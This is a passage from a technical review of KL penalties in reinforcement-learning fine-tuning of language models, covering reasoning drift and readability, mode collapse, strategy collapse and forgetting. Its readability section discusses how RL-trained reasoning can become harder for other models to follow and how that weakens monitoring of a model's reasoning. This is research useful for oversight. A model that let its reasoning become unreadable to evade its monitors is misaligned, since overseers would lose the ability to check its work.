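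Under these assumptions, training on the reward permits unlimited drift. For example, a policy could always write the reasoning a person would be least likely to write, then give the best answer. Mixing more of this policy into the starting model never lowers the expected reward, but it increases the drift without limit. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example texts, keeps drift below a finite limit because its loss covers the reasoning as well as the answer.

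Sullivan and Koller also prove that for any limit on drift, some looser limit allows a higher reward:

1. The policy with the highest reward always gives the likeliest answer and never any other.
2. People sometimes give other answers. The policy gives those zero probability, so its drift is infinite.
3. Take the best policy within the limit and mix in a little of the highest-reward policy. The expected reward of the mixture is a weighted average of the two, so it is higher than before.
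4. The mixture still gives every text some probability, so its drift is finite. But it earns more than the best policy within the limit, so it must lie outside the limit.

The proof doesn't show how much reward a given limit costs, as Sullivan and Koller acknowledge. For a single question, the cost is easy to calculate if we ignore noise in the answer key. Suppose people answer correctly with probability $h$ and the model with probability $p$. Drift is lowest if the model's correct solutions look like those of people who succeed and its wrong ones look like those of people who fail:

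$$\mathrm{LD}_{\min}=h\log\frac hp+(1-h)\log\frac{1-h}{1-p}.$$

The table takes $h=10\%$. The last column gives the lowest possible KL in the direction of the standard penalty, from the model to people.

| Model's accuracy | Lowest drift | Lowest KL, standard direction |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| 90% | 1.76 | 1.76 |
| 99% | 3.82 | 2.22 |
| 99.9% | 5.89 | 2.29 |
| 100% | infinite | 2.30 |

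In the reverse direction, the KL divergence is infinite only at perfect accuracy. In the standard direction it is finite even then, so a limit above 2.3 wouldn't cap the reward on this question, while a limit of 1 would cap accuracy at 69%.

The policies in this table are also readable, since they write only what people write. They drift only because they make human mistakes less often, so the theorem doesn't show that an accurate model must become hard to read. Sullivan and Koller reply that on very hard tasks most human reasoning leads to wrong answers, so a model that kept the reasoning and changed only the answers would be using the words to mean something else. But the model could also learn the rare human argument that works. If one person in a million finds it and the model gives it 99% of the time, the drift is only 4.6. Keeping the model readable lowers its reward if no such argument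 exists, or if training finds an unreadable one first.

### Readability in trained models

Sullivan and Koller trained three small base models on grade-school mathematics, using either supervised fine-tuning or DAPO, with five seeds each. They cut off each piece of reasoning at ten points and had three other small models guess which answer it was leading to, without seeing the question. In the table, a negative readability difference means the reasoning from reinforcement learning was harder to follow. The "before" column includes cases where the model answered correctly but then wrote another question.

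| Model | Accuracy before | After reinforcement learning | After supervised fine-tuning | Readability difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1B | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 |
| Gemma, 1B | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 |
| Qwen, 1.5B | 61% | 79% | 63% | +0.02 |

Checkpoints of matched accuracy showed similar differences. Sullivan and Koller think drift appears when a model has to discover new behaviour. Qwen could already solve most of the problems and mainly had to learn to stop after answering. Their explanation is plausible, but it rests on one model that differs from the other two in many ways. They also found that Llama and Gemma models trained by reinforcement learning from different seeds had more trouble following each other's reasoning than their fine-tuned counterparts did, so a model trained from another seed may be a poor monitor.

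These runs used DAPO, which has no KL penalty, so they don't show how one would affect readability. Sullivan and Koller also say they haven't yet tested the theorem about reward. They cite DeepSeek's finding that a penalty for mixing languages made a model's reasoning more readable but lowered its performance. They also cite Jose (2025), which found that removing illegible passages from reasoning models' working lowered the models' performance considerably, so those passages were useful.

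A better default would let a model reason readably with less drift. If the default already reasons readably and gets 90% of answers right, the minimum drift needed for 99% accuracy falls from 3.82 to 0.14. Developers could create such a default by first fine-tuning a model on clear, correct solutions.

An entropy bonus would probably make reasoning less readable, because it rewards random tokens. A visitation penalty over complete transcripts equals the KL penalty on whole responses, so it has the same drawback. If the penalty compared only outcomes, such as the files in a repository, the reasoning could drift as much as it does without a penalty. Nobody appears to have tested how either kind of penalty affects readability.

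### Why a KL penalty doesn't guarantee variety

Variety matters when people draw several answers from a model, such as ten story ideas or a hundred attempts at a proof. Dymetman cites several studies in which training on right-or-wrong rewards raised the success rate of a single attempt but lowered the chance that at least one of many attempts would succeed, sometimes below the original model's.

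Korbak and colleagues recommended the KL penalty partly as protection against this kind of collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that KL and entropy penalties prevent it, but only in the sense that every action keeps a nonzero probability. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows how weak that guarantee is. If the default gives two answers equally often, a reward difference of 0.1 and a KL coefficient of 0.001 make the better answer $e^{100}$, or about $10^{43}$, times as likely as the other under the best policy. The worse answer still has a nonzero probability, but in practice it will never appear. With a learned reward, a difference of 0.1 may be noise.

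A larger coefficient can keep both answers, but only within a narrow range of values. In another example from the same paper, one answer has a reward of 0.75 and a default probability of 1.7%, while a better one has a reward of 1 and a default probability of 0.26%. The two are equally likely at a coefficient of about 0.13. The better answer is 1.8 times as likely at 0.1 and ten billion times as likely at 0.01.

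With a right-or-wrong reward, the best policy under a KL penalty keeps the relative probabilities of correct answers the same as in the default, whatever the penalty's coefficient. This preserves the variety among correct answers but doesn't increase it. As the coefficient approaches zero, the policy approaches what Dymetman calls the *filtered model*, which is the default restricted to its correct answers.

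GX-Chen and colleagues count that as collapse too if the default strongly favours one answer, because they want every good answer to be likely. Their method raises the reward for good answers that the default rarely gives, so that all good answers become equally likely. On creative questions, one version produced an average of 4.6 distinct kinds of answer, compared with 4.0 under GRPO, and also scored higher on a separate reward model. But in the earlier example with three replies, it would make the garbled correct reply as common as the clear one. The method helps when the default's preferences are only habits, but it discards useful information when they reflect quality.

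### Why training can miss the filtered model

GX-Chen and colleagues also rewarded a 3-billion-parameter model for answering either "1" or "2". They trained it with ordinary KL penalties at several coefficients, and in all but one run the model ended up giving only one of the two numbers. The best policy would have kept both answers in the default's proportions, so the collapse must have come from the training process.

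Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) describe a likely cause in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose training adjusts one number per answer, whose softmax gives the probabilities, by following the gradient of expected reward. Then

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_iA_i-p_jA_j,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of answer $i$ and $A_i$ is its reward minus the current average. Two correct answers have the same $A$, but the more common one gets a larger push because the model produces it more often.

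In the earlier example with vague, clear and garbled replies, solving the equations without a penalty shows that the odds of the clear reply over the garbled one grow from 9 to 1 at the start to 25 to 1 when half the replies are correct, 73 to 1 at 90% correct and about 240 to 1 at 99%. The filtered model would keep them at 9 to 1. The clear reply is both more common and better here, but the same process would favour a common reply over an equally good rare one.

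An entropy or KL penalty changes the objective and therefore the equation, so Sinha and colleagues go too far in presenting collapse as inevitable even with such penalties. They themselves say that a KL penalty opposes the pressure to collapse but needs careful tuning. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) found in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* that, in a toy task with 100 actions and two equally rewarded regions, GRPO covered both regions with any positive KL coefficient. The penalty can therefore preserve variety in a simple case, but its pull is proportional to the coefficient, and at 0.001 it may be too weak to have much effect within a training run.

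The network may also be unable to represent the filtered model. Dymetman illustrates this with sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, which are correct if the first and last tokens match. The default is correct 35% of the time. The trained policy conditions only on the previous token, so its choice of the last token can't depend directly on the first.

With a coefficient of 0.2, the policy put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, which it could produce by copying the previous token. With a coefficient of 0.1, it put 97% on 000 alone. The filtered model gave about half its probability to the six correct sequences that this policy almost never produced at either coefficient.

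The policy's short memory explains why it stopped producing those six, but not why it also stopped producing 111 and 222. It can represent a mix of 000, 111 and 222 in the default's proportions, which is always correct and closer to the default than 000 alone. That mix therefore scores higher at every positive coefficient, so gradient ascent must have failed to find it. Dymetman reports that a policy that conditions on all the earlier tokens also collapses at small coefficients, even though it can represent the filtered model exactly.

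He suggests training toward the filtered model directly. The KL from the policy to the filtered model is infinite if the policy ever makes a mistake, but the KL from the filtered model to the policy is finite and rewards the policy for covering all the correct answers. But in the toy task, the short-memory policy that minimises this second KL is correct only 39% of the time, so training for variety can greatly reduce accuracy when the network is too limited.

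### When a model loses whole strategies

Losing variety can also reduce the reward. In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) trained Qwen and Phi models on reasoning problems with five recipes, including GRPO with a KL penalty and GRPO with a penalty on Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL. With every recipe, accuracy on a mathematics contest improved for a while and then dropped abruptly.

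They attribute the drop to *strategy collapse*. They define a strategy as a group of responses whose probabilities tend to rise and fall together during training. On a set of mathematics problems, these groups largely matched recognisable solution methods. They argue that training concentrates on one strategy until the model can no longer solve problems that need others.

They also prove that a KL or Jensen–Shannon penalty can't prevent the policy from concentrating on the best strategy if that strategy's reward advantage over the next best is large enough relative to the coefficient. For example, suppose the default uses two methods equally often, and one succeeds 80% of the time and the other 79.5%. With a KL coefficient of 0.001, the best policy chooses the better method 99.3% of the time. A larger coefficient would keep both methods in use, so a well-chosen coefficient can still work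 for a given problem, even though the theorem shows that no single one works for every problem. Huang and colleagues instead prompt the model with several methods during training and balance progress across them. This beat the other recipes by up to 13.4 percentage points on Qwen and 11.5 on Phi.

An entropy bonus doesn't solve the problem, because the best policy under it also depends exponentially on reward differences. Sinha and colleagues tested GRPO with an entropy bonus on a grid with four equally good regions, and the agent still concentrated on one. Dividing each reward by how often its outcome had occurred let the agent cover all four. A bonus for the entropy of visited states would target outcomes more directly than a bonus for random actions.

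A KL penalty on state visits would preserve the default's mix of outcomes only if the coefficient were large enough. A chi-squared penalty could preserve less of that mix when the coefficient is small. In the example with a reward difference of 0.1 and a coefficient of 0.001, the best policy under a chi-squared penalty never gives the lower-reward answer. None of these papers tests whether visitation penalties preserve variety.

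### KL and forgetting

Training on a new task often damages old skills, a problem known as *catastrophic forgetting*. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) could predict much of the damage from the forward KL between the starting model and the trained one, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$, measured only on the new task.

Researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. They compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning (GRPO without a KL penalty) across dozens of training settings. For the language model, they measured forgetting on unrelated tests, such as general knowledge, common sense and coding. When the two methods reached the same accuracy on the new task, reinforcement learning left these scores nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning lowered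 them substantially.

They then studied the effect in a small network that could classify both handwritten digits and clothing. They trained it further to tell even digits from odd ones, counting any even digit as a correct label for an image of an even digit, so many different policies could be perfectly accurate. The table shows how much of the variation in forgetting about clothing each measure explained.

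| Measure of change | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Forward KL | 96% |
| Reverse KL | 93% |
| Total variation | 80% |
| Changes in the network's internal activations | 52–55% |
| Changes in the network's weights | 34–58% |

In the language models, forward KL explained 71%.

Shenfeld and colleagues also tested whether the relationship is causal. For the small network, they calculated which perfectly accurate labels were closest to the original network's predictions. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on an RL-trained model's outputs matched reinforcement learning, so the policy that training reaches seems to matter more than the algorithm used to reach it.

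Reinforcement learning usually stays closer to the model's default behaviour than supervised fine-tuning does, because the model learns from its own responses. On science questions, a method that trained only on the model's own correct responses behaved much like GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, while one that learned from both right and wrong responses written by others behaved much like supervised fine-tuning.

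Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward reaches the always-correct policy closest to the starting model. That policy is the filtered model if the network can represent it. But they model training as a series of exact projections, which roughly means keeping the correct responses, refitting the model to them and repeating. Ordinary gradient steps needn't behave this way, and in the three-reply example they raised the odds from 9:1 to 240:1.

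*Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker link between KL and forgetting. Models trained with reinforcement learning again moved less and forgot less, but a larger KL didn't always mean more forgetting. The correlation across models, methods and datasets was only 0.52, so a straight line would explain about 27% of the variation. Some of the difference from the earlier result may be noise, because each KL estimate used only 100 examples.

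In *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026) treat a model as a mixture of old and new behaviour and separate two kinds of forgetting. The old behaviour's share of the mixture can fall to zero, or the old behaviour can keep its share but change. If the two behaviours don't overlap, the loss for supervised fine-tuning on new examples includes $\log\frac{1}{1-w}$, where $w$ is the old behaviour's share. This term is lowest at $w=0$, so training removes the old behaviour even if the model had learned it perfectly.

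In their model, minimising reverse KL toward a target that includes the old behaviour preserves that behaviour's share, and barely changes the behaviour itself if it is very different from the new one. But the target already contains the desired share, so the result doesn't show that training on a reward alone would preserve it. The old behaviour's share also depends on the KL coefficient. If the default gives the old and new behaviours equal shares and the new one earns 1 more unit of reward, a coefficient of 1 leaves the old behaviour with a 27% share, but 0.1 leaves it with 0.005%.

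It is still unclear how much an explicit penalty adds when the model already learns from its own responses. In Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments, models trained this way kept most old skills without a penalty. Their result with the closest accurate labels suggests that staying even closer could preserve more of them, but they didn't train GRPO with a penalty for comparison. A penalty may matter more in long runs or when training reuses old responses.

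Designers can also mix examples of old tasks into the training data. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan show that in supervised fine-tuning, if old examples make up 10% of the data, the best model keeps a 10% share for the old behaviour. With reverse KL, old examples leave the objective unchanged but prevent batches from missing the old behaviour by chance.

An entropy bonus could increase forgetting, because it pulls a model with strong learned preferences toward random choices. A penalty on visited states alone could fail to prevent forgetting. The coding agent that changed 20 harmless habits left the repository as it was, but its actions had a KL of 10.2 from the default's. If forgetting depends on how much the actions change, that agent could lose unrelated skills while the penalty stays at zero. None of the forgetting studies tests an entropy bonus or a visitation penalty.
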